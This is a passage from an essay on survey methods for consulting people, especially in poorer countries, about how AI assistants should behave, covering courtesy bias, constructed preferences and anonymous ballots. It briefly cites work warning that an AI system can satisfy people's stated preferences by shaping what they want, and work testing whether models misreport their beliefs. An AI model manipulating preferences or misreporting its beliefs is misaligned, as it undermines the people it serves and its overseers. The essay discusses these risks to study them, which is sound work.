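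The role of AI literacy is also open to doubt. Differences in democracy alone accounted for 49% of the variation in acceptance between countries, and adding AI knowledge, confidence and training raised this to 88%. But people rated their own confidence in using AI. Those who favour the top end of every scale will report both more skill and more approval, making it look as if skill leads to approval.

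### Does a scale measure the same thing everywhere?

Before comparing average scores, researchers should check that the questions work alike in each country. They usually describe an answer like this:

answer = starting point + strength of link × attitude + random error

A scale has scalar invariance if, for each question, the starting point and the strength of the link between attitude and answer are the same everywhere. Two people with the same attitude should then give the same answer on average, wherever they live.

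Tests of this kind are rare for questions about AI. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, Oksanen, Osma and colleagues analysed 20,173 responses from 12 countries and found scalar invariance for five questions about people's confidence that they can learn to use AI. But that confidence is not an attitude to AI, and only two of the countries, Brazil and South Africa, weren't high-income. The samples from both leaned towards educated people with good access to technology. The paper also cites a review of 16 AI literacy scales, none of which had been tested across cultures.

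A scale can pass a test of whether its questions work the same way across countries and still contain courtesy bias. Suppose people in one country add half a point to all five answers out of politeness, and each question is equally strongly linked to the attitude. The result would look exactly like a more positive attitude, so the test would not detect the bias. Adding questions worded in the opposite direction would help expose acquiescence.

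### How much each explanation can account for

Real differences in opportunity and exposure probably explain much of the gap in Anthropic's interviews, because they account for which hopes and worries people mentioned as well as how many. The choice of participants probably explains much of the disagreement between Anthropic and Pew about Latin America. Face-to-face interviewing can't explain the gap in any survey where everyone answered online. In Pew's 2025 figures, people who gave no answer account for about three of the five points of difference in concern, which leaves little for face-to-face interviewing to explain.

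Political institutions could account for up to about two-fifths of the gap in KPMG's survey, and less if the democracy score partly stands in for something else. The effect of wording varies by survey. Middle-income countries were about five points less worried than high-income ones on Pew's question but nine points more worried on GlobeScan's, though some of that shift must come from differences in age and sampling.

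Courtesy towards the sponsor remains the hardest explanation to judge because none of these surveys measured it. Even a weak effect could account for the gap. If 92% of Sub-Saharan African participants had concerns, as in North America, only about one in nine of them would have had to keep quiet to produce the 18% who voiced none. In Bangalore, the interviewer's claim to own the blurred video changed the answers of more than one in nine drivers. The evidence against courtesy is which worries people mentioned, not the size of the gap.

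One survey could separate most of these explanations. It would draw representative samples in, say, five poorer and five richer countries, and first ask people whether they had heard of AI. In each country, a random half would answer to an interviewer and the rest privately on a tablet, with recorded questions for those who can't read. Within each half, a random group would be given statements in favour of AI and the others the opposite statements. The survey would also name either an AI company or a local university as its sponsor, again at random. If the gap between poorer and richer countries narrowed on the tablets or when the university was named, courtesy would be part of the reason for it. If the gap changed direction with the wording, acquiescence would be part of the reason. A gap that remained after all three changes would be much better evidence of a real difference in opinion.

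With 2,000 people per country, or 20,000 in all, the survey could measure to within about three percentage points how much private answering changed the gap. That margin doesn't account for differences between countries or for sampling people from the same neighbourhoods. Pew interviewed 28,333 people outside the United States for its 2025 survey.

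## Is a courteous answer a false one?

If Kenyans praised AI to an interviewer but were less positive about it on a private tablet, a pollster would probably treat the tablet answers as their real opinions and call the difference bias. This assumes that each person has a truer answer that a good method can uncover. Sometimes that is plainly right. The farmer noticed that the assistant had a pest's name wrong before the visitor asked for her opinion, so when she called it very good, she knew what she was leaving out. But she may not have had any view on whether a machine should correct an elder until somebody asked her.

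Psychologist Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* begins with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, which matches the view that values exist, like body temperature, and people report them with some error. The second calls them as they are, which matches the view that people know their values as surely as the multiplication table. The third says that pitches "ain't nothing" until he calls them. The research Slovic reviews mostly supports the third umpire's view, which suggests that people often form their values as they answer.

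### The case for a hidden answer

The economist Timur Kuran defines a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). Someone who chooses to convey a different preference is falsifying their own, as the farmer did when she praised the assistant.

Realists can accept that people sometimes don't know what they want. Another economist, Charles Plott, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. He argued that people facing an unfamiliar task are easily biased, but that with enough practice and enough at stake they arrive at considered choices, which reflect stable preferences. If he is right, the farmer's opinion after a whole season with the assistant might be a much better guide to her preferences than her opinion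 after ten minutes. The hypothesis is weak in that unstable answers can hardly ever count against it, since a realist can always say that people needed more practice.

Realists can also describe what a real preference looks like. Ghafouri and colleagues, who are critical of how AI developers use people's ratings, accept that genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and when questions are reworded, predict what people do, and fit their related attitudes. If the farmer still objects to the visitor's rule next month, also objects when a nurse corrects an elder in front of his family, and switches off any assistant that does the same, it would be unreasonable to say she has no view.

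People can give fairly consistent answers even to moral questions they have probably never faced. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. The study repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions, reordering the details each time so that people wouldn't remember them. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when it involved many trade-offs. This consistency doesn't prove that they had a preference before the first session, because someone who works out an answer from the same facts in the same way each time will also reach the same answer.

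### Answers made on the spot

For a study published in 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average.

When the gamblers had to choose between the safe bet and the long shot, they split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

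Someone who keeps valuing one bet more highly while preferring the other can lose money without playing either. Suppose he values the long shot at 12 chips and the safe bet at 8, but prefers the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 12, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for 8. He has lost 4 chips and holds neither bet, so the cycle can repeat.

Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they name a price, and more on the chance of winning when they choose. Neither answer is meant to please anyone, and it is hard to say which one is the gambler's real preference. Plott himself ran experiments with David Grether in 1979 to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A realist can say that these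 people had finally discovered what they wanted, but the penalties may only have made them consistent. In any case, villagers face no such penalties when their answers about AI conflict.

The form of a question can also lead people to give nobler reasons. In one experiment that Slovic describes, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. In another, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. When other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the one that saved more lives. Choosing makes people look for a reason they can defend, such as saving lives. Villagers may therefore emphasise respect more when a consultation asks them to choose between a respectful assistant and an accurate one than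 when it asks how many wrong answers they would put up with.

Slovic expects people to construct preferences when options are complex and unfamiliar, as AI behaviour is to most people. The cover of Lichtenstein and Slovic's book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, describes people using whatever cues are available, "even when these cues lead us astray".

Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of this in PRISM. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The greeting offers almost nothing to have an opinion about, but a thoughtful person could see the reply about West as either balanced or evasive. Of 44 cases in which someone gave conflicting scores to identical replies, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 resembled the greeting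 and 14 resembled the reply about West. These cases are few, and careless clicking could explain some of them.

If a person had no underlying view, distortion can't mean a gap between her view and her answer. It could instead mean that her answer depends on something she would say has no bearing on the question.

Suppose the visitor tells a random half of a village that he likes the rule about correcting elders, and the other half that he dislikes it. Of those who heard he likes it, 60% approve of the rule, compared with 35% of the others. A realist will ask which figure is closer to the truth, but on the constructive view, perhaps neither is. The visitor has learned that at least a quarter of the villagers' answers depended on his opinion.

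Whether those answers are distorted depends partly on how the villagers regard his influence. One might take his opinion as advice from someone who knows the machine, like a mechanic's advice about a pump, and be happy to say so. Another might be annoyed to learn that it had influenced her at all.

If asking a question helps to form the answer, the asker is partly responsible for that answer. Slovic quotes a proposal that survey designers should work as "architects" who build a defensible answer rather than "archaeologists" who dig one up. That is a fair description of a good consultation, but it is alarming when the survey designer also sells the product. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that an AI system can satisfy people's stated preferences by shaping what they come to want. A developer that runs its own consultation could shape people's preferences in the same way before training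 begins.

### When reticence is the answer

The idea of a private answer is open to objection. The farmer has always lived among people her words could please or offend, and she may think that a decent opinion takes them into account. An organiser who gives her an anonymous ballot asks her to set aside her ties to guests, elders and family, then treats her answer as what she really thinks.

Indigenous scholars have made similar arguments about research in general. Margaret Kovach, a Canadian scholar of Plains Cree and Saulteaux ancestry, lists relationality and protocols among the characteristics of interviews within an Indigenous framework. According to Times Higher Education's *Decolonising interview methods*, preparing for such an interview might mean taking part in ceremonies and planning how the research will give back to the community. Edwards (2026), in *Trusting and Discomfort*, describes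 a New Zealand project in which Māori and settler-descended researchers are experimenting with including ancestors as co-researchers. The project challenges the assumption that researchers can know people apart from their environment and their past. Individual ballots leave out ancestors and decisions that households make together.

A reticent answer sometimes means that something is wrong with the question. In *Learning How to Ask* (1986), the anthropologist Charles Briggs analysed the blunders he had made while interviewing Spanish speakers in northern New Mexico. *Decolonizing knowledge production in and through interview research* (Briggs, Eckert and Coussios, 2025) describes the first of them. At 19, Briggs arrived with a borrowed cassette recorder and 12 questions for George López, a well-known wood carver. He asked how López had begun carving. López looked at the ceiling and said "who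 knows!" Briggs asked how López's father had begun, got the same reply, and didn't try the third question.

López must have been willing to help, because he and his wife, Silvianita, had asked Briggs to write a book about them. Briggs argues that interviews let researchers control a conversation and get around a community's usual limits on who may tell what to whom, which can depend on age, kinship or gender, but that people then gradually return to the community's own rules of conversation. Briggs was a teenager trying to direct an elder with a list of questions, and López didn't go along with it.

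However, the Lópezes also had a firm private opinion. Their customers saw the carvings of saints and animals as signs of primitive piety and closeness to nature. According to Briggs, the couple saw them as small wooden models of the customers' racist stereotypes, which they carved to avoid working for white bosses. This view was the reason they wanted the book, so they hadn't made it up to satisfy a researcher's question. The relational critics are right that a badly placed question can produce silence, but people who stay silent may still have a definite opinion.

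An anonymous ballot doesn't stop anyone from voting for harmony either. If the farmer thinks machines should respect elders, she can still say so on paper, just without an audience. A critic could reply that merely asking young people to judge old ones is disrespectful, even in secret. The organisers should find out whether people feel that way before printing the ballots.

Suppose the visitor proposes another rule, under which the assistant would tell the head of a household what the other members have been asking it. The farmer's niece lives with her husband's parents. At the village meeting, her father-in-law approves of the rule, and she says she does too. Later, alone with the nurse from the next village, she says she would stop asking the assistant about her health under this rule.

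A defender of the relational view can say that the daughter-in-law wasn't lying at the meeting. She behaved as she thinks a daughter-in-law should, and she may hope for the same from her own daughter-in-law one day. But that is a view about how to behave at meetings, and the visitor would be wrong to record it as a view about what an assistant should reveal. Confiding in a trusted woman may also be the proper way to disagree in her village. If so, respect for the village's customs is a reason to take her private objection seriously.

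The case is harder if the niece adds that she would accept the rule to keep the peace. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of whatever goals she has, including goals that don't benefit her. The niece might sincerely put family harmony above her own health. The visitor should then report both that the rule would harm her and that she is willing to accept it, and a single vote, public or secret, can't record both.

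### Deference without an audience

Her mother-in-law approves of the same rule and says so to everyone, including the nurse. She has deferred to the men of the household all her life and can't see why a woman would keep questions from them. She privately believes the answer she gives, so a different interviewer or a secret ballot wouldn't change it.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has fitted it to the limits of her situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives Jon Elster's example of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. It also describes Martha Nussbaum's account of Vasanti, an Indian woman who saw her husband's violence as painful and bad but part of a woman's lot.

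Das and Nicholas argued that in traditional societies such as India, a typical rural woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing her family's welfare, so the idea of personal welfare may not apply to her. Sen, who came to the problem through this argument, agrees that people can see themselves this way, but points out that such perceptions vary and can change, for instance when women take paid work outside the home. He also thinks these perceptions help inequality survive, because "the underdog comes to accept the legitimacy of the unequal order". A lack of protest is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong, since undernourishment and illness harm people whether or not they complain.

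Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, goes further and argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. The argument is persuasive about Vasanti, but an AI developer could use it to throw out any answer he dislikes. The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to treating women who live under restrictive customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She describes a community of Sufi women in India who live in seclusion and veil in public. They say openly that these customs limit their education and movement, but they also value the propriety and standing they gain. They have weighed the costs, and an outsider who discounts their answer is mostly substituting his own.

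Adaptation happens in rich countries too. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a successful college student who spends a lot of time and money trying to have the right look. People in these countries who tell a pollster they don't mind companies tracking them may also have adapted, if they have never had much choice.

The mother-in-law's answer should therefore count as her answer. It may have been shaped by her circumstances, which is a good reason to find out whom the rule would burden, and in this household that is the niece.

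### Would she stand by it?

A developer who wants to respect a culture of deference has to distinguish a farmer's belief in deference from answers she gives out of deference. She may believe that the young shouldn't contradict the old, which is a view about how people should treat each other, and perhaps about how machines should treat them too. She may also approve of a rule because a visitor seemed to favour it, in which case her approval is mostly evidence of what the visitor seemed to want.

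Out of courtesy to a guest, she approved a rule that would make a machine discourteous to elders. If the developer adopted it in the name of respecting her culture, he would be overriding the part of that culture he was asking her about. If she opposes correcting elders whatever the visitor seems to want, and thinks nephews and nurses shouldn't do it either, she probably holds this as a value. Training can easily lose the difference between a courteous answer and a value because, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, standard methods treat feedback the same way whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

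Another test is whether people would stand by an answer after learning how the asker obtained it. The philosopher John Christman proposes a similar test for desires. In the encyclopedia's account, a person's desire is authentically her own if she could reflect on how she came to have it without judging it badly or recoiling from it. A value instilled by a strict upbringing can pass this test. The farmer could trace her respect for elders to her mother's scoldings and be grateful for them. But if she heard that approval of the visitor's rule had gone from 35% to 60% depending on what he said he liked, she might well tell him to ignore her yes.

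Checking whether a respondent stands by her answer means asking her again, and she may say yes just to be polite to a guest. She could also abandon an answer she meant, since people in the Philippine survey took a repeated question as criticism and changed their answers. People may even stand by answers they never gave, as annotators did in *Aligning to Illusions*.

The visitor's evidence also applies only to the village as a whole. He knows that at least a quarter of the answers depended on his opinion, but he can't tell any particular woman that hers did, and she may prefer to think that only her neighbours' answers did. Even if she accepts that she copied him, she might decide on reflection that the rule is a good one. He would need to ask her what she thinks of the rule now and what she thinks of how she first came to approve of it.

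The philosopher Paul Benson raised a deeper objection to an earlier version of Christman's test. Some norms are so ingrained that a person wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquire them. The mother-in-law would pass the test easily, because she could proudly describe exactly how her family taught her to defer. Her daughter-in-law would still stop asking the assistant about her health.

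## How can a consultation make disagreement easier?

Blair and colleagues have a theory of misreporting that explains why the farmer praised the visitor's assistant. They argue that people misreport on a sensitive question only when they have someone in mind, think that person can find out their answer, think that person prefers a particular answer, and expect a different answer to have bad consequences, such as embarrassment, lost money or physical danger. If any one of these beliefs is missing, the answer should be honest. Most of the remedies that survey and development researchers use are meant to remove at least one of them.

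People can also answer in a way that protects their self-image, and privacy won't change those answers. The theory leaves out people who agree because they are tired, and better questions would help them more than privacy would.

### Before the visit

An organiser can stop people from trying to please the sponsor by not naming it. In Bangalore, most of the praise for the blurred video disappeared when the interviewer didn't say that one of the players was hers. But people deciding whether to take part should know who will use their answers, especially if an AI company will train a model on them. People left to guess the sponsor may also suspect the government, as many Afrobarometer respondents did.

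Varying the sponsor's description is usually better than hiding it. If a company and an agricultural college run a consultation together, organisers can name the company first in a random half of the introductions and the college first in the rest. If approval is higher when the company comes first, some people are probably trying to please it. The test is weak because everyone hears both names, and it needs a larger sample than a single introduction would. With an ethics committee's approval, organisers could instead name the sponsor at the end and let people withdraw their answers. However, those who most dislike the company may be the most likely to withdraw, which would make the remaining answers too favourable.

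Draft questions also need testing. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone a draft question, then asks what the person took it to mean and how they reached their answer. Lau and Nugroho describe how Gallup tested its AI questions this way in November and December 2025, with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Local interviewers spoke to both users and non-users of AI.

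Participants mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool ChatGPT. Gallup tried defining AI as something that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but this confused people. The final definition lists common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know. Gallup also decided to ask first whether people had heard of AI, and to skip the questions about attitudes if they hadn't. Without this step, people may give opinions on AI without having heard of it, as many Kenyans did when Pew asked how they felt about it.

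One draft question asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. It drew more thoughtful replies than the other general questions, but many participants would not choose one or the other. An Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but also worried about jobs in his country and feared that AI would kill people. A British participant was more worried about people starting their careers than about being personally affected. Gallup dropped the question and now asks about each feeling separately.

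Most projects can afford an average of 12 cognitive interviews per country, which is enough to find a word that nobody understands but too few to show how common a misunderstanding is. In the village, an interviewer might learn that "correcting an elder" makes people think of shouting at him in the street, which isn't what the visitor meant. Cognitive interviews are a poor test for courtesy bias, however, because the participant is still talking to a researcher. Gallup's participants were willing to criticise a question, but that is easier than criticising a guest's product.

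### Rewriting a leading question

Replacing "Do you agree?" with a choice between two defensible options removes acquiescence, because someone who habitually agrees with statements can't agree with both sides. It also makes the organiser's preferred answer less obvious.

A forced choice suits a decision between incompatible actions. For example, an assistant that has information contradicting an elder's advice must either tell the farmer or keep quiet. Gallup's experience doesn't argue against forced choices for such decisions, because it concerns hope and worry, which people can feel together and which are better asked about separately.

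The visitor might have asked the farmer:

> Our assistant protects farmers from bad advice. Do you agree that it should tell them when an elder is wrong?

This tells her whose assistant it is and gives a reason for saying yes, but none for saying no. It also settles that the elder is wrong. A better version would be:

> An elder advises a farmer to spray her crop today. The assistant has information that spraying today could damage the crop. Some people would want the assistant to tell her this. Others would want it to suggest that she talk to the elder again, without saying that he may be mistaken. Which would you prefer, or would you want neither?

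Mentioning "some people" and "others" lets the farmer know that neither answer will shock the interviewer. The organisers should first check that some people do hold each view, which they can do during the cognitive interviews.

The new question is longer and harder to remember when read aloud. Its writers also chose both options, so people who want something else can only say "neither". The order of the options can affect which one people pick, so interviewers should read them in random order. The order can still affect individual answers, but the same option won't benefit every time.

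Another drawback, suggested by Slovic's experiments, is that choosing makes people look for a reason they can easily defend, such as respect. A follow-up question can introduce a downside: "Suppose that keeping quiet meant that one family in 20 lost part of its harvest. Would you still prefer it?" Someone who says yes has chosen to give something up for the principle, though only hypothetically.

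### During the visit

Assigning interviewers at random shows how much the interviewer affects the answers, though it doesn't make anyone more honest. Suppose 40% of people in each of two villages privately approve of the visitor's rule. His presence adds 20 points to reported approval, while the nurse's adds nothing. If he interviews one village and she interviews the other, the villages appear to disagree, with 60% approval in one and 40% in the other. If the team flips a coin to decide who visits each house, both villages report about 50%, and the 20-point gap appears between the interviewers instead. The average is still 10 points too high, but the team can now see that people answer the two interviewers differently.

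This takes more travel, because both interviewers have to visit both villages, and everyone needs an interviewer who speaks their language. It also takes more than two interviewers to learn much about the cause, as the Bangalore experiment showed.

The person asking the questions should have had no part in building the product. Dell and colleagues recommend this, and cite an Indonesian study in which patients' reluctance to criticise made it hard for government health workers to collect useful feedback. A World Bank blog post describes a similar practice in development research, where teams try to run a survey at a different time from the programme it evaluates, and with different staff. An AI developer could demonstrate the assistant and leave, and a college employee could ask villagers about it a week later. But the employee might not be able to explain why the assistant did something odd,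 and villagers may still see the two visits as one project.

Letting people answer without the interviewer seeing may change their answers much more. In *Measuring Norms and Enumerator Effects*, Álvarez-Aragón and Champeaux compared ordinary interviews with private answers on tablets among 847 women in rural Benin. Many couldn't read, so an interviewer read each question aloud several times, and the tablets showed the possible answers as pictures. Each question had its own colour and number so the interviewer could check that everyone was on the right one before reading it out.

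Women who answered privately gave less egalitarian answers. They were 36 percentage points less likely to say that they decided how to spend their own money, 27 points more likely to call housework a woman's job, and 38 points more likely to say that a wife's business activities slowed down her husband's farming. Privacy could likewise lead people to give answers about AI that a developer would welcome less.

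However, privacy wasn't the only difference between the groups. The women with tablets were also the ones chosen by lot for business training and a subsidy for growing pineapples. These women answered at their first training session, while the others answered at home, and the two groups had different interviewers. Álvarez-Aragón and Champeaux argue that hopes about the programme would have worked against their main results, and that interviewers' characteristics don't explain the gaps.

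Some women may also have pressed the wrong picture, since many were new to tablets. Random mistakes pull results towards an even split, which can look like a change of opinion. But random mistakes alone wouldn't explain why the answers differed systematically on the questions that interviewers influenced most. A consultation could check for mistakes by including a few questions with known answers.

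More privacy can also mean fewer answers. Women answering privately were much less likely to agree to an optional sensitive question, and among the students, only those with an AI interviewer skipped questions.

For people who can't read, another option is to play recorded questions through headphones. Álvarez-Aragón and Champeaux cite a Senegalese experiment in which this method raised reports of partner violence by 4 to 7 percentage points. They note that recordings mostly suit yes-or-no questions and that each language needs its own recording. If an AI project had its assistant read out the questions instead, people would be judging the assistant while using it.

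Asking about events gives people a polite way to report problems. The farmer may not want to call the assistant poor, but she could answer "What did it say when you asked about the insects?" without insulting anyone. Interviewers could also ask when she last followed its advice and whether anyone in her household has stopped using it. People have to answer these questions from memory, after several weeks of real use. The answers also reveal more about whether the assistant works than about what it should value.

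People who want to be helpful can do so by complaining if the visitor asks for criticism, as in "We can fix two things before the harvest. What should they be?" Samiksha's workers became more critical of chatbots once they understood that they weren't being evaluated themselves. Dell and colleagues also mention a researcher who encouraged criticism by placing product tests inside dramatic stories. In a consultation about AI, a villager might play a shopkeeper deciding whether to stock the assistant.

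People asked to name faults may invent some to be helpful, so these questions can help find problems but are a poor way to measure how many people have them. To estimate how much hints about the wanted answer change responses, a team could give randomly assigned groups opposite hints, as de Quidt and colleagues did.

### Hiding individual answers

Indirect methods let researchers estimate how many people hold a view without learning whether any particular person does. The best known is the list experiment. A random half of the respondents hear a list of harmless statements and report only how many are true for them. The others hear the same list with a sensitive statement added:

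share who hold the view = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

The harmless statements in the village might be that someone owns a radio, grows vegetables, has a relative in the city and sold crops last month. The sensitive statement could be "I would rather the assistant never told anyone that an elder is wrong." If people report an average of 2.1 true statements without the sensitive one on the list and 2.4 with it, the estimated share who agree with it is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, or 30%.

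This works only if people count honestly and if adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how they answer the others. The list also fails to hide the view of anyone for whom all five statements are true, since a count of five reveals it. Designers therefore include some statements that are true for nearly everyone and some that are true for hardly anyone.

The list method is imprecise because only half of the respondents hear the sensitive statement and the harmless ones add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that its variance is typically about 14 times that of a direct question, so a team would need 28,000 people to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers. Under the same assumptions, the 30% estimate from 500 villagers would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 14% or as high as 46%. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive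 statement in one of them, roughly halves the variance.

A list experiment can still be worth using if courtesy bias is strong enough. With 1,000 people, it is likely to be more accurate than a direct question that is off by more than 5.6 percentage points, according to the corrected figure in the paper's *Errata*. But it is poor at comparing groups. Even with 2,000 people, it would often miss a difference of less than 20 percentage points between men and women.

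These calculations assume that people understand the task. In *(Mis)Measuring Sensitive Attitudes with the List Experiment*, Kramon and Weghorst (2019) tested simple lists in Kenya about food and daily activities, which people had little reason to hide. Over 40% of people gave a count that didn't match their direct answers, and the errors were concentrated among less educated and less numerate respondents. When the researchers asked about political violence, the standard list produced a lower estimate of support than a direct question did, though it should have produced a higher one if it made people franker. Letting people count in private helped a lot, as did combining this with cartoons.

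In *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying*, Kao and Lust (2022) also used cartoons, and had interviewers in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia turn their backs while people counted how many statements were true for them. Interviewers still reported that 55% of respondents had revealed which statements those were. People with no more than primary schooling were somewhat more likely to do so. Kao and Lust suggest that such failures could be one reason why Blair and colleagues' review of thirty years of list experiments found so little misreporting. If so, misreporting may be more common than the review found.

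Randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, hides answers by adding chance to them. In one common version, each person rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. She must say "no" if she rolls a one and "yes" if she rolls a six, and she answers truthfully on any other number. A "yes" could therefore just mean that she rolled a six. Because the chances are known, researchers can work out the true share for the whole group:

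share who say yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

true share = (share who say yes − 1/6) ÷ 4/6

If 45% say yes to the question "Would you rather the project took its assistant away?", the true share is (0.45 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or about 42%. When opinion is evenly divided, this method needs about 2.25 times as many people as a direct question for the same precision.

Randomised response gives wrong estimates if people ignore the die. Someone who rolls a six has to say she wants the assistant gone, even if she loves it, and she may find that too rude to say. *Sex, lies, and measurement* (2021) describes consistency checks on list experiments and other forms of randomised response in surveys about sexual and reproductive health in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire. Many respondents appeared not to follow the instructions, and the researchers couldn't easily tell what kind of people did this. Development Impact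 had already concluded that indirect methods give different results from direct questions, but that nobody was quite sure which were right.

An anonymous paper ballot is simpler and much more precise. In a 2025 paper, *Unbiased and Accurate*, Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud describe what they call a ballot-bag. Each person marks an answer privately, folds the paper, puts it into a transparent bag and mixes it with the others. People can see that nobody will be able to find their paper again.

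The team asked 8,385 young Egyptians whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers, using a direct question, a double list experiment and the ballot-bag. Among men, 8.7% said yes to the interviewer and 13.2% said yes on the ballot. The list experiment gave 15.3%, which the team couldn't distinguish from the ballot result, but the list experiment's standard error was 3.4 times as large. The team estimates that 3.5% of the men who said no on the ballot had said yes to the interviewer. Some of them may have thought saying yes to the interviewer would help them get into an assistance programme.

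The ballot bag has drawbacks. The team lost bags containing about 9% of the responses, although this hardly changed the results. Nearly all the respondents had finished primary school, but in a village where many people can't read, researchers would need to add pictures and have someone read the questions aloud. Researchers also can't connect a ballot to the rest of a person's interview. They can print details such as sex on the paper, but too many details would identify people in a small village.

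| Method | People needed for the precision of 2,000 direct answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,000 | The interviewer hears the answer |
| Anonymous ballot | About 2,000 | Nobody can connect it to other answers |
| Randomised response with a die | About 4,500 | People may ignore the die |
| Double list experiment | About 14,000 | People have to count twice |
| Single list experiment | About 28,000 | Many people miscount or reveal their answers |

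For most AI consultations, the ballot is the best of these methods. List experiments and randomised response make more sense on the phone, where nobody can pass round a ballot bag, but they need large samples of people who are comfortable with instructions and numbers.

### Making room for dissent in meetings

Ballots are useful in meetings too, because people who vote privately before and after the discussion don't have to take sides in public. Morales and Samahita (2025) found in *Conformity and Silence* that people expressed less conservative views on race and gender when they knew their answers might be published. Those experiments were online and in the United States, but a villager speaking in front of her in-laws is even easier to identify.

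People who vote before discussing a question may not have thought about it yet, and they may defend a hasty opinion once they have written it down. A secret vote also doesn't reveal anyone's reasons, so it can't replace the discussion.

Separate meetings can help people who wouldn't contradict someone of higher rank. Dell and colleagues cite an experiment in which higher-status members of a group changed their opinions less often than the others. They also cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with plainly wrong answers. A consultation about household privacy could meet older men, younger men, older women and younger women separately, because splitting people only by sex would put the farmer's niece in the same room as her mother-in-law.

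Groups that meet separately don't hear one another. The elders may never learn why younger women object to a rule, and people who have to live together won't have resolved their disagreements. A later joint meeting can help if the facilitator presents each group's reasons without names, though in a small group people may guess who said what.

A local facilitator will notice who has stopped talking but may be related to the people under discussion. Someone from a nearby village, paid a fixed fee whatever the result, is a reasonable compromise. Time to build trust also matters. *Measuring the Measurement Error* describes how local researchers spent several days with a random subsample of people after a survey, building trust before asking them again about matters such as theft and drug use. The follow-up suggested that some groups had underreported sensitive behaviour in the survey. Few AI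 projects could afford to spend several days with every participant, but some could afford it for a small subsample.

Finally, the official record should include the minority's view and how many people held it. If a meeting doesn't have to report a consensus, the people who disagree have less reason to give in. A vivid complaint from one person could get as much space as the opinion of half the village, so the record should give vote counts as well as reasons. It should also leave out details that would identify the person who complained.

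### What researchers have tried with AI

Gallup tested its draft questions on AI users and non-users before the survey, but few of the other remedies have had a comparable trial with questions about AI. Participants in Google DeepMind's discussions gave private ratings before and after the group talked, and Samiksha's organisers explained to workers that they were evaluating the chatbots. Neither project had a comparison group that went without these steps. The Bangalore experiment did, but its product wasn't an AI.

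The rest of the evidence comes from questions about migration, elections, violence and family life. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments on AI models rather than people, to detect beliefs that the models might misreport. These methods will probably shift people's answers about AI in the same direction as their answers on other subjects, but nobody knows by how much. A consultation that uses one should therefore keep an ordinary version for comparison.

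### A protocol for a modest budget

A small team that can reach about 400 people could proceed as follows.

1. Choose three decisions that the answers could actually change. Write each as a choice between two options that local people hold, and allow "neither".
2. Try the questions on 10 to 12 people, including some who have never used AI. Ask them to explain each question in their own words, then rewrite whatever confused them.
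3. Ask a local college or clinic to run the interviews. Tell participants who is paying and who will use the answers, and keep the developer's staff away.
4. Select people at random and assign them at random to at least four interviewers. Read the options in random order.
5. Begin with events, such as the last time someone used the assistant and what went wrong. Then ask everyone for two things to fix.
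6. Have 300 people answer the three main questions on anonymous picture ballots and the other 100 answer aloud, again at random. Include one easy question with a known answer to catch misunderstandings. If people answer independently, the ballot results will have a margin of error of about 6 points, and the gap between spoken and private answers one of about 11. That is precise enough to detect a distortion as large as Bangalore's but could miss a small one.
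7. Hold separate meetings for people who might silence one another, with a facilitator from outside the village and a private vote before and after.
8. Publish the ballot results alongside the spoken answers, with the minority's reasons next to the majority's.

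## Can distorted answers be corrected afterwards?

Most AI consultations have already happened, so their organisers can no longer use ballot bags to collect answers. Statistical methods can correct some of the distortion, but each correction needs information collected during the consultation. Courtesy towards the sponsor is especially hard to correct for because it can shift everyone's answers in the same direction, leaving no undistorted answers to compare them with.

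### Asking for the opposite

Acquiescence is the easiest distortion to correct. Suppose a team runs a split ballot like Javeline's in Kazakhstan. Half the village hears that the assistant should tell farmers when an elder is wrong, and 64% of them agree. The other half hears that it should not, and 52% of them agree.

In the simplest model, a share *a* of people agree with anything. Among everyone else, a share *p* favours the rule and the remainder favours its opposite. Then

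agree with the rule = a + (1 − a) × p

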